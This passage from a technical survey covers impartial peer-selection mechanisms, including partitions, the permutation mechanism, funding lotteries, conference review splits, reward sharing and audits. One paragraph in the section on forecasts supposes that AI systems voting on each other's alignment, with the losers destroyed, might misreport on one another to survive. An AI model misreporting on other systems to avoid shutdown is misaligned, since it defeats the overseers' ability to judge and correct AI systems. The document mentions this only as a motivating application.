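2. Toss another coin to decide which group is eligible for the prize.
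3. Count only the nominations that members of the other group give to members of the eligible group.
4. Give the prize to the eligible person with the most counted nominations, using a fixed order to break ties. If nobody is in the eligible group, draw a winner at random.

The designer ignores nominations made by members of the eligible group, so they cannot affect the result, and members of the other group cannot win. The groups have to be random because, if the designer fixed them in advance, all the nominations might be between members of the same group, leaving none to count.

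To find the approximation ratio, let x be the most popular candidate, with s nominations. The coin tosses put x in the eligible group with probability 1/2. If x is eligible, each of x's supporters is in the other group with probability 1/2, so the designer counts s/2 of x's nominations on average. The winner has at least as many counted nominations as x. The winner's expected support is therefore at least

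1/2 × s/2 = s/4

and the ratio is 1/4. (Olckers and Walsh put the first probability at 1/3 in their survey, but with two groups and a fair coin it is 1/2.)

The ratio cannot be higher than 1/4, because there may be only one nomination in total. The nominee is then certain to win only if the nominee is in the eligible group and the nominator is in the other, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, everyone eligible has zero counted nominations, and the tie-break may favour somebody else.

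Fischer and Klimm show that the guarantee improves when the most popular candidate has more nominations. It is 3/8 with two nominations and about 0.44 with ten. It never exceeds 1/2, because the most popular candidate is in the judging group half the time.

### Juries

In a jury mechanism, some participants serve as jurors and choose the winner from among the rest. The two-group mechanism uses about half the participants as the jury, and random dictatorship uses a jury of one. A larger jury provides more opinions but is more likely to include the best candidate, who then cannot win. With ten jurors drawn at random from 100 participants, the best candidate misses out one time in ten, compared with half the time when there are 50 jurors.

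Juries are easy to explain, and they resemble the panels of disinterested reviewers that research funders already use. In *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, Niemeyer and Preusser (2025) model a designer who wants to give a prize to whoever would put it to best use, and who has some idea of how the participants' information relates to merit. They find that juries are optimal only when there are two participants and the designer may keep the prize, or when there are at most three participants and the designer must award it.

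With more participants, a jury mechanism wastes information by deciding who will judge and who will compete before anyone reports. A better rule lets the reports determine who judges whom. If an impartial rule gives i the prize after a certain set of reports, i must still win when only i's report changes, so the designer cannot use i's opinion in that situation. But if the others had reported that i was a weak candidate, the designer could have ruled i out and used i's opinion of the rest.

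The best rule is usually too complicated to use. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that even finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They suggest a simpler alternative in which the designer ranks all the participants using what others report about them, then draws one at random from those above a cut-off, such as the top ten. This person wins if they would have made the cut-off whatever they had said about their rivals; otherwise, the designer keeps the prize.

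If eight of the top ten pass this test, each of the eight wins with probability 1/10, and the designer keeps the prize with probability 1/5. The method comes close to the best possible result when no participant's report has much effect on their own rank. This is likely if, for example, each researcher can assess only the few others who work in the same subfield. The method is less suitable for a small group in which everyone knows everyone.

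### Taking participants one at a time

The permutation mechanism of Fischer and Klimm also lets reports determine who judges. In effect, participants join the jury when they lose. Fischer and Klimm arrived at it by splitting participants into more than two groups and considering the groups in turn. With k groups, the ratio is at least (k − 1)/2k, which is 1/4 for two groups, 1/3 for three and 0.45 for ten. The permutation mechanism takes this to the limit by considering each person separately:

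1. Put the participants in a random order. The first person becomes the provisional leader, with a score of zero.
2. Take the next person, the challenger. Count the challenger's nominations from everyone earlier in the order except the leader.
3. If this count is at least equal to the leader's score, the challenger takes over. The new leader's score is their number of nominations from everyone earlier in the order, including the old leader. If the count is lower, the leader stays, with the same score.
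4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody is left. The last leader wins.

Suppose there are five participants, a, b, c, d and e. a nominates b, b nominates c, and c, d and e all nominate a. So a has three nominations, b and c have one each, and d and e have none. If the random order is d, b, c, a, e, the mechanism runs as follows.

| Challenger | Leader and score | Challenger's count without the leader's nomination | Result |
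|---|---|---|---|
| b | d, 0 | 0 | b leads with 0 |
| c | b, 0 | 0 | c leads with 1, from b |
| a | c, 1 | 1, from d | a leads with 2, from d and c |
| e | a, 2 | 0 | a stays and wins |

A different order, such as a, d, e, b, c, can produce a worse result. First d and then e take the lead with a score of zero, and b replaces e with a score of one, from a's nomination. The last challenger is c, whose only nomination is from b. The designer ignores that nomination because b is the leader, so b wins. If the designer had counted it, c would have tied with b and taken the lead, so b would have lost by nominating c.

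Over all 120 possible orders, a wins 74 times. The winner has 2.23 nominations on average, about 74% of a's three.

The mechanism is impartial because the designer uses a person's nominations only after that person has lost the lead or failed to take it, and so can no longer win. The order is random, so participants cannot influence it.

Bousquet, Norin and Vetta (2014), in *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection*, give a short proof that the ratio is at least 1/2. Let x again be the most popular candidate, with s nominations, and suppose that j of x's supporters come before x in the order. When x is the challenger, the designer counts at least j − 1 of these nominations, since at most one of the supporters is the leader. If x takes over, x's score becomes j. If x fails, the leader's score must be higher than x's count, so it is at least j. The leading score never falls, so the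 final winner has at least j nominations either way. In a random order, j is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to s, so its average is s/2.

This improvement over two groups reduces privacy, because the designer has to process the nominations person by person and so must know who nominated whom. Fischer and Klimm point out that a mechanism with a few large groups can process each group's nominations together, which gives the group's members partial anonymity. They leave open whether another rule could achieve a ratio of 1/2 with more anonymity.

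### Why no rule can guarantee more than half

Alon and colleagues had already shown that no impartial rule could guarantee more than 1/2, and conjectured that some rule would achieve it. The proof of the limit starts with two people, a and b, who nominate each other. Their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so at least one of them, say a, wins with probability at most 1/2. If a withdraws the nomination of b, impartiality requires a's chance to stay the same, but a is now the only person with a nomination. The winner's expected support is therefore at most 1/2, while the best choice has support 1. The argument still holds with more people, as long as the others neither give nor receive nominations.

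### When everyone nominates somebody

This proof depends on a case in which only one person nominates anybody. Bousquet and colleagues call these cases "extremely unnatural" and note that a popular candidate in a large group would normally have more than one supporter. The guarantee rises if the designer can rule out such cases.

| What the designer can assume | Ratio of the permutation mechanism | Upper limit for any impartial rule |
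|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone nominates at least one person | at least 7/12 | 3/4 |
| Everyone nominates exactly one person | 2/3 | 76/105 (about 0.724) |
| The most popular candidate has very many nominations | close to 3/4 | 1 |

In *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) proved the results for the case where each person makes exactly one nomination. Requiring a nomination helps because the nominations must then contain a circle, such as a nominating b, b nominating c and c nominating a. However people are ordered, at least one person in the circle comes after the person who nominated them, so somebody scores at least one and the winner always has at least one nomination.

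The ratio of 2/3 comes from a case in which one candidate has two nominations and a large number of others have one each. It is then almost certain that somebody reaches a score of one, and the most popular candidate has a realistic chance only if both supporters come earlier in the order. This happens with probability 1/3. The winner's expected support is about

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3

which is 2/3 of the two nominations that the most popular candidate has. If that candidate has ten nominations instead of two, the guarantee rises to 8/11, or about 0.73.

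Cembrano and colleagues also showed that another rule can do slightly better, with a ratio of 2105/3147 (about 0.669). With five or fewer participants, it uses random dictatorship, which guarantees a ratio of at least 0.7. With six or more, it uses the permutation mechanism with probability 825/1049 (about 79%). The rest of the time, it uses a rule that does well in the permutation mechanism's weakest case, when only one person has more than one nomination.

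This second rule varies Tamura and Ohseto's method, which allowed more than one winner. Roughly, it gives the person with the most nominations a 1/2 chance of winning, or 3/4 if they would still be at least two ahead after withdrawing their own nomination. A runner-up who could have come first by withdrawing their own nomination also has a 1/2 chance. Any remaining probability goes to a default winner, whom the designer draws at random beforehand and whose nomination does not count.

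This raises the guarantee from 0.6667 to 0.6689. The improvement is too small to matter to a prize organizer, but it proves that the permutation mechanism is not optimal when everyone makes exactly one nomination. Nobody has yet closed the gap between 0.6689 and the upper limit of 0.724.

### When the most popular candidate has many nominations

A large number of nominations helps the permutation mechanism only up to a point. Bousquet and colleagues describe a case in which the most popular candidate has s nominations and a large crowd of rivals have about s/2 each. Some rival almost certainly comes after all of their own supporters and reaches a score of s/2. The most popular candidate can beat this only if more than half of their supporters come earlier, which happens about half the time. The winner's average support is then about

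1/2 × s + 1/2 × s/2 = 3s/4

The mechanism loses support here because a random order often puts the best candidate too early, before most of their supporters. The slicing mechanism of Bousquet and colleagues uses some of the nominations to put strong candidates later. It has three stages:

1. Draw a small random sample by including each participant with probability ε. People in the sample cannot win. Their nominations provide an estimate of everybody else's support. With ε = 0.05, for example, a candidate with four nominations from the sample has an estimated total of 80.
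2. Sort the remaining participants into slices, so that people in the same slice have similar estimates.
3. Go through the slices from the weakest to the strongest, keeping a provisional leader. As people lose, add their nominations to the count.

By the time the designer reaches the strongest slice, nearly everyone in the weaker slices has lost, so their nominations count. The best candidate may also have many supporters within the strongest slices. To use their nominations too, the designer first eliminates most members of each slice at random, then compares those who remain. This may eliminate the best candidate. But if that candidate has many supporters in the strongest slices, one of them can win instead with little loss, because they are nearly as popular.

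The ratio is at least 1 − 8ε, so the designer can bring it as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small ε, provided that the most popular candidate has enough nominations. The number required does not depend on how many people take part, but it grows in proportion to 1/ε⁸. With the constants in the published proof, guaranteeing a ratio of even one half would require about ten trillion nominations. Bousquet and colleagues did not try to find the smallest sufficient number, and the mechanism may work well with far fewer. Their theorem shows that near-perfect impartial selection is possible in principle, but it gives no guarantee for a prize whose most popular candidate has 50 nominations.

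### Measuring the shortfall in nominations

The shortfall in nominations, like the ratio, can measure how close a rule comes to the best choice. If the winner has five nominations and the most popular candidate has eight, the ratio is 5/8 and the shortfall is three. An additive guarantee limits the shortfall, so missing the best candidate by one nomination always counts as a small mistake.

Olckers and Walsh attribute this measure to Caragiannis and co-authors, who showed that when everyone makes exactly one nomination, a lottery can keep the expected shortfall to a constant multiple of √n, where n is the number of participants. With 10,000 participants, √n is 100. Ignoring the constant, a shortfall of 100 is modest if the favourite has 2,000 nominations, but the bound guarantees nothing if the favourite has only 80.

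A deterministic rule can also keep the shortfall to a multiple of √n if everyone makes exactly one nomination and the rule is allowed to award no prize. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the rule can still choose badly when all the candidates have few nominations, since the shortfall is then small whoever wins.

The results are weaker when people may nominate as many others as they like. Cembrano and colleagues report that the best lottery known for this case has a shortfall that grows slightly faster than n^(2/3). No deterministic impartial rule can guarantee a shortfall below n − 1, the largest possible, since nobody can receive more than n − 1 nominations.

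### Adding an outside forecast

A forecast of who will be most popular, perhaps from an expert who is not competing, can also help the designer. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (October 2025), Cembrano and colleagues judge mechanisms that use such a forecast by two ratios. Consistency is the share of the highest support that a mechanism guarantees when the forecast is right, and robustness is the share it guarantees however wrong the forecast is. Always giving the prize to the predicted winner has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0.

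One suggested application of impartial selection is voting among AI systems. Under some proposals, AI systems would vote on which of them are out of line with human ethics, and people would destroy the ones voted against. Each system might therefore gain by misreporting on the others.

Their mechanism changes the order in which the permutation mechanism considers people. The designer gives the predicted winner a fixed number, ρ, set between 1/2 and 1 to express confidence in the forecast, and gives everyone else a random number between 0 and 1. The designer then considers people from lowest number to highest.

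If the forecast is right, each of the predicted winner's supporters comes before the predicted winner with probability ρ. By the same argument as before, the final winner has at least ρ times the best support on average, so the consistency is ρ. If the forecast is wrong, in the worst case the most popular candidate's only nomination is from the predicted winner, who comes before that candidate with probability 1 − ρ, so the robustness is 1 − ρ. For example, setting ρ to 3/4 guarantees, on average, at least three-quarters of the best support if the forecast is right and a quarter if it is wrong.

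No impartial rule can improve on this trade-off when people may abstain. Suppose that a and b nominate each other and the forecast names a. If a withdraws the nomination of b, only a has a nomination and the forecast is right, so a's chance of winning is at least the consistency. If b withdraws instead, only b has a nomination and the forecast is wrong, so b's chance is at least the robustness. Withdrawing a nomination does not change one's own chance, so both bounds also hold when a and b nominate each other. Their chances then add up to at most 1, so the consistency and the robustness do too.

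A simpler way to get the same two guarantees is to sometimes give the prize straight to the predicted winner and otherwise run the ordinary permutation mechanism. But then a candidate whom everybody else nominates could lose to the predicted winner, and this risk would not shrink as the group grew. With the modified order, such a candidate loses only if they are one of the first two people, which is unlikely in a large group.

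Forecasts help more when everyone makes exactly one nomination. The designer can then put the predicted winner last and order everyone else at random, which gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2. Without a forecast, the permutation mechanism guarantees 2/3 of the best support. Using the forecast raises that guarantee to all of the best support if the forecast is right and lowers it to 1/2 if it is wrong. The guarantee falls because the designer never counts the nomination made by the predicted winner, who is last. Cembrano and colleagues prove that no impartial rule with a consistency of 1 can have a robustness above 1/2.

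A cautious designer can toss a coin to choose between this method and the ordinary permutation mechanism. This gives a consistency of 5/6 and a robustness of 7/12. In every version, the forecast must not depend on the participants' own reports. Otherwise, a participant could gain by influencing it, and the mechanism would no longer be impartial.

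## Choosing several winners and the cost in accuracy

Research funders and conferences usually have many prizes, which makes impartial selection easier in one respect. Giving one grant in thirty to the wrong applicant matters less than giving the only prize to the wrong person. Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues point out in *Impartial Peer Review* that Alon and colleagues' lottery for several prizes guarantees a share of the best possible support, and that this share approaches 1 as the number of prizes grows.

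Fixing the number of prizes in advance creates difficulties, however many there are. The designer cannot decide each person's result separately, because one person can gain a place only if another loses one. In the earlier example with three people and two prizes, impartiality determined everyone's result and left a prize that nobody could take. There would have been no contradiction if the designer could have withheld that prize.

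### Letting the number of winners vary

Tamura and Ohseto's rule, plurality with runners-up, gives a prize to whoever has the most nominations, including everyone tied for first. If a single leader is ahead by one nomination, any runner-up who nominated the leader also wins. Such a runner-up could have forced a tie by nominating somebody else, and the extra prize removes the reason to do so. People therefore win exactly when they would be first, or tied for first, if the designer ignored their own nomination.

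Suppose five people nominate one another in a circle: a nominates b, b nominates c, c nominates d, d nominates e and e nominates a. Everyone receives one nomination, so all five win. The table shows what happens if a switches from b to c.

| Person | Nominations after the switch | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | wins | one behind c, and nominated c |
| b | 0 | loses | two behind c |
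| c | 2 | wins | has the most nominations |
| d | 1 | loses | one behind c, but nominated e |
| e | 1 | loses | one behind c, but nominated a |

After the switch, a still wins, but b, d and e lose their prizes. (In their version of this example, Olckers and Walsh count b as one nomination behind c, but b has lost its only nomination.) No winner is ever more than one nomination behind the leader, which is the best that an impartial rule can guarantee. However, the designer cannot predict the number of prizes, and one person's vote can change it from five to two. Tamura and Ohseto also describe a version with at most two winners, but it breaks ties by a fixed order, which favours people early in the order.

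A threshold, which Mackenzie examined in a 2020 study of papal elections, also lets the designer decide each person's result separately. The designer sets the threshold at more than half of the votes. Anyone who receives at least that many wins the prize, and otherwise nobody does. At most one person can reach the threshold, and nobody's vote counts towards their own total. In the five-person circle, the threshold is at least three, so nobody wins before or after a's switch.

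The designer can apply a threshold to anonymous ballots, because the earlier result against anonymous voting assumed that someone must win. Olckers and Walsh report that a threshold is the only deterministic impartial rule that allows anonymous ballots, treats all candidates alike, always chooses a unanimous nominee and never penalises an extra nomination. The drawback is that nobody wins when opinion is divided.

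Lotteries also perform better when they can leave a prize unawarded. For two prizes, Bjelde, Fischer and Klimm run the permutation mechanism through a random order and then through the same order in reverse. If the same person wins both times, they award only one prize. This option raises the guarantee from 7/12 to 2/3 of the best possible support.

### A lottery for everyone who could have won

A funder needs the number of winners to stay close to what its budget allows, and no applicant can read every proposal. Let k be the number of grants and m the number of proposals that each applicant reviews, which is also the number of reviews that each proposal receives. After the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried asking applicants to review one another, Kurokawa and colleagues proposed a mechanism called credible subset:

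1. Find the k proposals with the highest scores.
2. Add any applicant who would have been in the top k if they had given zero to every proposal they reviewed. Call the number of people added p.
3. With probability (k + p)/(k + m), draw k winners at random from this pool. Otherwise, fund nobody.

Applicants can lower the scores of only m rivals, so they can climb at most m places. This means that p is never more than m. Applicants cannot affect whether they are in the pool, because that depends on where they would stand if they gave everyone zero. But they can affect how many others are in it, and in a smaller pool each member would have a better chance of being drawn. The possibility of funding nobody cancels this advantage. Each member of the pool wins with probability

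(k + p)/(k + m) × k/(k + p) = k/(k + m)

which does not depend on p. With 30 grants, nine reviews each and three people added, the funder draws winners from a pool of 33 about 85% of the time and funds nobody the other 15%. Each person in the pool has a 77% chance of a grant.

The mechanism therefore guarantees at least k/(k + m) of the support the funder would get by choosing the highest scorers if everyone were honest. This share is high when there are many more prizes than reviews per person. IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, accepted 413 papers in 2013 and gave each committee member fewer than ten to review, so the guarantee would have been about 98%. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that no impartial mechanism can guarantee a noticeably larger share in large groups where k equals m².

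A public agency would find it hard to defend funding nobody, even occasionally. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) simulated a competition like the NSF's, with 130 proposals. When credible subset funded anyone, it chose about as well as taking the highest scorers, but it funded nobody too often to be practical. Extra reviews made this happen more often, because they increase m.

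Kurokawa and colleagues had already suggested fixing this by keeping each person's chance at k/(k + m) but spreading the shortfall across all the outcomes. In the example above, the funder would then always award 25 or 26 grants instead of sometimes awarding none, and the average number of grants would be the same.

### Letting outsiders decide each group's share

The mechanism that Aziz and colleagues designed, exact dollar partition, always awards all k prizes. It improves on the ordinary way of using a partition mechanism for several prizes, in which each group receives the same number. That works badly if most of the best candidates happen to be in one group. Exact dollar partition lets outsiders' opinions determine how many prizes each group receives:

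1. Split the participants at random into groups of nearly equal size, and ask each person to grade m people outside their own group.
2. Rescale the grades so that each person gives out exactly one point in total.
3. Give each group a share of the k prizes equal to its share of all the points.
4. Within each group, give the prizes to those with the most points.

Suppose that 18 people in three groups of six compete for six prizes. Everyone in the first group gives their point to members of the second, and everyone in the second and third groups gives theirs to members of the first. The first group has 12 points, the second has six and the third has none, so the groups receive four, two and no prizes respectively. An ordinary partition would give each group two prizes, so two people in the third group would win even though nobody supported them.

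Participants cannot affect their own group's share, because everyone gives exactly one point to outsiders whatever they report. They also cannot affect their rank within the group, because only outsiders' grades count.

The shares are rarely whole numbers. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, four groups compete for five prizes and have shares of 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Each group receives one prize, and a lottery decides which group gets the fifth. The last group has a 55% chance of winning it.

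No deterministic rounding method can both stay impartial and always award the right number of prizes. Reviewers cannot change their own group's share, but they can move points between the other groups. To stay impartial, the designer must therefore round each group's share the same way whatever the other groups' shares are. With three or more groups, the designer must round a share of 1.5 in the same direction for at least two of them. If those two groups each have 1.5 and the rest have whole numbers, the designer awards one prize too many or too few.

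The method can award prizes to weak candidates when they are grouped with an outstanding one, because the outstanding candidate's points can earn the group extra prizes.

In the simulations, exact dollar partition chose between 0.5% and 5% more of the best proposals than an ordinary partition, and its results varied less. With 30 grants and four groups, the gain was about one good proposal. On average, exact dollar partition chose about one fewer good proposal than simply picking the highest scorers when everyone reported honestly. That comparison favours picking the highest scorers because it assumes honesty, whereas impartial mechanisms are meant for situations in which people might not be honest.

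### Judging each proposal separately

*PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) applies a threshold to each proposal. If a funder can support k out of n proposals, a proposal that deserves support should usually rank in the top k/n of any set that includes it. Each reviewer therefore reads m proposals and nominates the best km/n of them, and a proposal wins if at least half of its reviewers nominate it.

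With 120 proposals, 25 grants and nine reviews each, this quota is 25 × 9/120 = 1.875. Each reviewer always nominates their first choice and nominates their second with probability 0.875. A proposal needs five nominations from its nine reviewers. The method is impartial because applicants do not review their own proposals and the result for one proposal has no effect on any other.

The funder can control only the expected number of winners. With 130 proposals, 30 grants and nine accurate reviews each, the basic method selects about 27 proposals on average, and raising the quota by 0.13 brings the average to 30. The funder must choose this adjustment before seeing the reports. Otherwise, reviewers could gain by withholding nominations from their rivals, because the resulting shortage of winners would lead the funder to raise everybody's quota.

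When competitors disagree, the number of winners can be far from the number of prizes. Suppose three people, a, b and c, compete for one prize, and a ranks b first, b ranks c first and c ranks a first. The quota is 2/3, so each of them wins independently with probability 2/3. All three win about 30% of the time, nobody wins about 4% of the time, and the average is two winners instead of one.

Mattei and colleagues compared PeerNomination with exact dollar partition in simulations with 120 proposals. PeerNomination usually found more of the best proposals, even when both methods had to choose the same number of winners. Exact dollar partition did better when each person wrote only five reviews. On average, PeerNomination selected slightly more winners than planned, usually by less than one.

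The simulated reviewers in these comparisons made few mistakes. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2021) and *PeerNomination* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) adapt the method for cases where reviewers are less reliable, by giving less weight to those who often disagree with others about the same proposals.

Weights can bring back the incentive to manipulate. Suppose a and b both review c, and a also reviews b. If b expects a harsh review from a, b can contradict a's opinion of c to make a look unreliable and lower a's weight. Lev and colleagues prevent this by splitting the applicants into two halves and having each half review only the other. Two people who review the same proposal are then always in the same half, so neither reviews the other. Each weight must also depend only on reviews of the proposals that the reviewer read. Otherwise, applicants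 might still influence the weights of their own reviewers.

With 120 proposals, 25 grants and nine reviews each, when four-fifths of reviewers ranked proposals at random, the best weighted version selected 2.28 times as many of the best proposals as the unweighted one. This was partly because few proposals had enough nominations in the unweighted version, so it awarded only about a quarter of the intended grants. When 40% of reviewers tended to reverse the true order, the weighted version selected 34% more of the best proposals than exact dollar partition did with the same number of winners. When all reviewers were accurate, the weighted version selected 4% fewer of the best proposals than the unweighted one.

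These results depend on reliable reviewers tending to agree. If most reviewers share a mistaken view, the weights count against those who are right.

Impartiality loses about one good proposal in 30, which is small compared with the inconsistency of ordinary peer review. Arbuzov and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same sample of papers, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. However, the simulations assign reviewers without regard to expertise, and separating rivals can reduce accuracy more when only a few people can judge each proposal.

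### When only some people can judge

At a conference, people may submit several papers, each with several authors, and may have to avoid judging papers from their own institution. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, represent these conflicts as a graph that links each reviewer to every paper in which they have a conflict of interest. To use a partition mechanism, the organisers must keep linked reviewers and papers in the same group. If A has written a paper with B, and B has written another with C, all three must stay together. A long chain of co-authors could therefore make it impossible to split the conference.

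Xu and colleagues checked the authorship links among submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and found that a suitable split was possible. Conflicts of interest between colleagues at the same institution would add links and make a split harder.

Even when a split is possible, the final ranking can respect only some kinds of agreement among reviewers. Suppose that every reviewer ranks all the papers they read from one set above all those they read from outside it. The method of Xu and colleagues then ranks a paper from the set above one from outside it whenever some reviewer has compared the two. But they also prove that, under mild assumptions about authorship, no strategyproof method can always respect agreement about individual pairs of papers.

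The organisers also lose some of the best-qualified reviewers, because a partition keeps people from judging anyone in their own group. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) measures this loss. Conferences commonly score how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper, from 0 to 1, and choose the assignment with the highest total. The study compares the highest possible total under a two-group partition with the highest total without one, assuming each person submits one paper.

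A random split keeps at least half of the total expertise on average, because any reviewer and author end up in different groups slightly more than half the time. Choosing the split carefully can help, but it can't always preserve every good match. Suppose that everyone writes one review and that, among three people, only A can judge B's work, only B can judge C's and only C can judge A's. Any split into two groups puts at least two of them together, which rules out at least one of the three good matches. If the whole conference consists of such trios, no split can keep more than 2/3 of the expertise.

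With m reviews per person, the corresponding limit is (m + 1)/(2m + 1), which is 4/7 for three reviews and 11/21, or about 52%, for ten. Dhull and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that always keeps at least this share. When each person does one review, a simpler method also works. The best assignment without a partition consists of circles in which each person reviews the next. The organisers place people from each circle alternately in the two groups. This loses no matches if the circle has an even number of people and one match if the number is odd, in which case the organisers can choose to lose the weakest.

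These limits describe the worst case, in which each paper has only m suitable reviewers. Most real papers have more, so the organisers can often replace a reviewer whom the partition rules out. On data from ICLR 2018, the algorithms of Dhull and colleagues found assignments with high expertise. The researchers also found no substantial unfairness from splitting people by expertise, which could have put most of the strong papers in one group, where they would compete with one another.

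### Sharing a reward

When the prize is divisible, such as the profit of a partnership, the designer can vary the amount paid out instead of the number of winners. The simplest impartial method gives each of n partners 1/n of the money to divide among the others, but it can produce the wrong shares even when all the partners agree on who did what. Suppose they agree that partner A did half the work and B and C did a quarter each. A divides its 1/3 equally, so B and C get 1/6 each from A. B and C each give A two-thirds of their 1/3, because A did twice as much as the other partner they are paying. A therefore receives 4/9 of the money instead of 1/2.

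De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) showed how to divide the money impartially and still give partners the right shares when they agree. With three partners, the designer can work out a's share from what b and c report. According to b, c did half as much as a, and according to c, b did half as much as a. So a's share is

1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2

The same method gives b and c a quarter each. Partners cannot change their own shares, because the designer calculates each share from only the other two partners' reports. If the reports conflict, the shares add up to less than the whole. For example, if b claims that c did as much as a, a receives 2/5, b still receives 1/4 and c receives 1/3, which leaves 1/60 of the money. The designer has to keep this remainder, because any partner due to receive it could gain by creating disagreement.

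Olckers and Walsh note that Spliddit, a website for fair division, uses the mechanism of de Clippel and co-authors to divide credit for joint projects. They found no study of whether it prevents manipulation there.

### Budgets and quotas

Many real selections have limits other than the number of winners. A telescope has limited hours, and some projects need more time than others. A conference may limit the number of papers in each subject. *Impartial Selection under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) shows that the two-group partition still guarantees 1/4 of the best possible total score, provided that removing a winner never breaks a limit.

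Better guarantees are possible if each person scores only one other. With a separate quota for each subject, a lottery can guarantee that the winners' total score is, on average, at least half the highest possible under the quotas, which is the best possible guarantee. The organisers find the highest-scoring selection that fits the quotas, then add everyone who could have joined it by changing their own report. Everyone in this enlarged group wins with probability 1/2, and the organisers can always arrange the lottery so that the winners fit the quotas.

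With a budget, the corresponding guarantee is 1/3, or 1/(d + 2) if each person scores up to d others. If each reviewer scores ten proposals, as a telescope might require, the guarantee is only 1/12, so the two-group partition has a better one.

Impartial rules can guarantee much more when every project is small compared with the budget. If each person scores d others and no project needs more than a fraction s of the total, a deterministic impartial rule can guarantee 1 − s(d + 1) of the best possible score. For example, the guarantee is 89% when each person scores ten others and no project needs more than 1% of the telescope's time. The rule reserves enough time for d projects of the largest size and fills the rest with the projects that have the highest scores relative to the time they need. It then uses the reserve to admit anyone who could have qualified by changing their own report.

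## Audits: checking reports and punishing false ones

Impartial rules lose some accuracy because they ignore certain reports or keep rivals from judging one another. A designer who relies on audits can count every report, including those that affect the reporter's own chances, and simply choose the candidates with the most support. The risk of punishment then has to keep people honest. Write q for the chance that the designer catches a false report, and F for the penalty, including anything the designer takes back from the liar. A liar gains ΔV and expects to lose qF, so someone who cares only about the prize and the penalty has no reason to lie if

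qF ≥ ΔV

If a prize is worth 100 and a lie raises the chance of winning it by 0.05, the expected gain from lying is 5. To offset that gain, the designer has to catch one lie in ten if the penalty is 50, or one in a hundred if it is 500.

The chance of catching a lie depends on how many reports the designer checks and how good the checks are. If a check exposes a false report 80% of the time, the designer must check one report in eight to catch one lie in ten. In the three-person contest described earlier, c gained 50 by lying, so a penalty of 50 would deter c only if the designer caught every lie. People near the line between winning and losing have the most to gain from lying, so a designer who can make only a few checks should concentrate on them.

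Deterrence is harder when the designer cannot be sure who is guilty. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023), which concerns cyberattacks, notes that this uncertainty lowers the expected penalty but also has subtler effects. In a peer mechanism, one such effect is that honesty becomes less attractive if the designer sometimes punishes honest people too. If an honest report brings the penalty with probability f, the condition becomes

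(q − f)F ≥ ΔV

Suppose the designer catches 10% of lies and wrongly punishes 5% of honest reports. A penalty of 50 then deters only gains of up to 2.5, and the designer would have to double the penalty to deter a gain of 5.

### When the heaviest penalty is losing the prize

Many designers cannot fine anybody. A research funder can reject a dishonest applicant's proposal, but this costs the applicant only the chance of a grant they would otherwise have had. In the running example, a liar wins with probability 0.25, so disqualification costs 25 on average, and the designer has to catch one lie in five. In general, someone who would win with probability p by telling the truth has no reason to lie if

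q ≥ Δ/(p + Δ)

The table shows what this means for participants who can all gain 0.05 by lying.

| Chance of winning if truthful | Chance of winning if lying | Share of lies the designer must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% |

Disqualification deters strong candidates more than those who expect to lose, because someone with no chance of winning honestly risks nothing by lying. Barring liars from later rounds makes the penalty heavier, but again mainly for people who would have had a good chance in those rounds.

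Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) find the best way to award a prize when a winner who made a false claim faces only a limited penalty. The candidates make claims about themselves, not about rivals, but the designer still has to deter false claims by people who have little to lose. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

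Adding weaker candidates to the shortlist gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose the penalty takes away 80% of the prize's value. A weak candidate who lies to get on the shortlist then keeps only 20% of the value if they win, so honesty is just as good for them if it gives them a one-in-five chance of being on the shortlist anyway. With few candidates, the best rule gives the prize to whoever makes the highest claim, but sets upper and lower limits on what candidates can claim.

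### Checking only where neighbours disagree

Random checks cost money even when everyone is honest. To catch one lie in ten among 1,000 claims for aid, an agency has to check at least 100 claims every year. Rai (2002), in *Targeting the Poor Using Community Information*, shows how neighbours' reports can make audits cheaper. In Rai's model, two neighbours, each either rich or poor, report on themselves and on each other. The agency can then audit only when their reports conflict.

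Suppose a is rich, b is poor and the aid is worth 100. If a claims to be poor, b's truthful report contradicts the claim. The agency checks a, refuses the aid and imposes a penalty. Since detection is certain, even a small penalty makes lying worse than telling the truth. If the agency checked only half of these disputes and paid the claimant in the rest, a would still receive 50 on average by lying, so the penalty would have to be at least 100. Claiming that b is rich doesn't help a either, because b will deny it and a check will show that b is poor.

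If both neighbours tell the truth, their accounts agree and the agency has nothing to check. Olckers and Walsh point out that the possibility of an audit may therefore be enough to keep people honest. But the threat has to remain believable. If inspectors find nothing for years, the agency may be tempted to dismiss them, and people who notice this can then lie safely. Rai also finds that neighbours' reports don't help direct aid unless audits can verify them.

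Agreement doesn't prove honesty, since two rich neighbours can each confirm that the other is poor. Rai deals with this by fixing each community's budget, but honest mistakes are a separate problem. Suppose 1,000 pairs of neighbours report honestly and know their own circumstances, but misjudge their neighbour's 10% of the time. About 200 of the 2,000 reports on neighbours will then conflict with what the neighbours say about themselves, and the agency will have to check them all even though nobody lied. Each check establishes whether a household is poor, but not whether the neighbour who got it wrong was lying.

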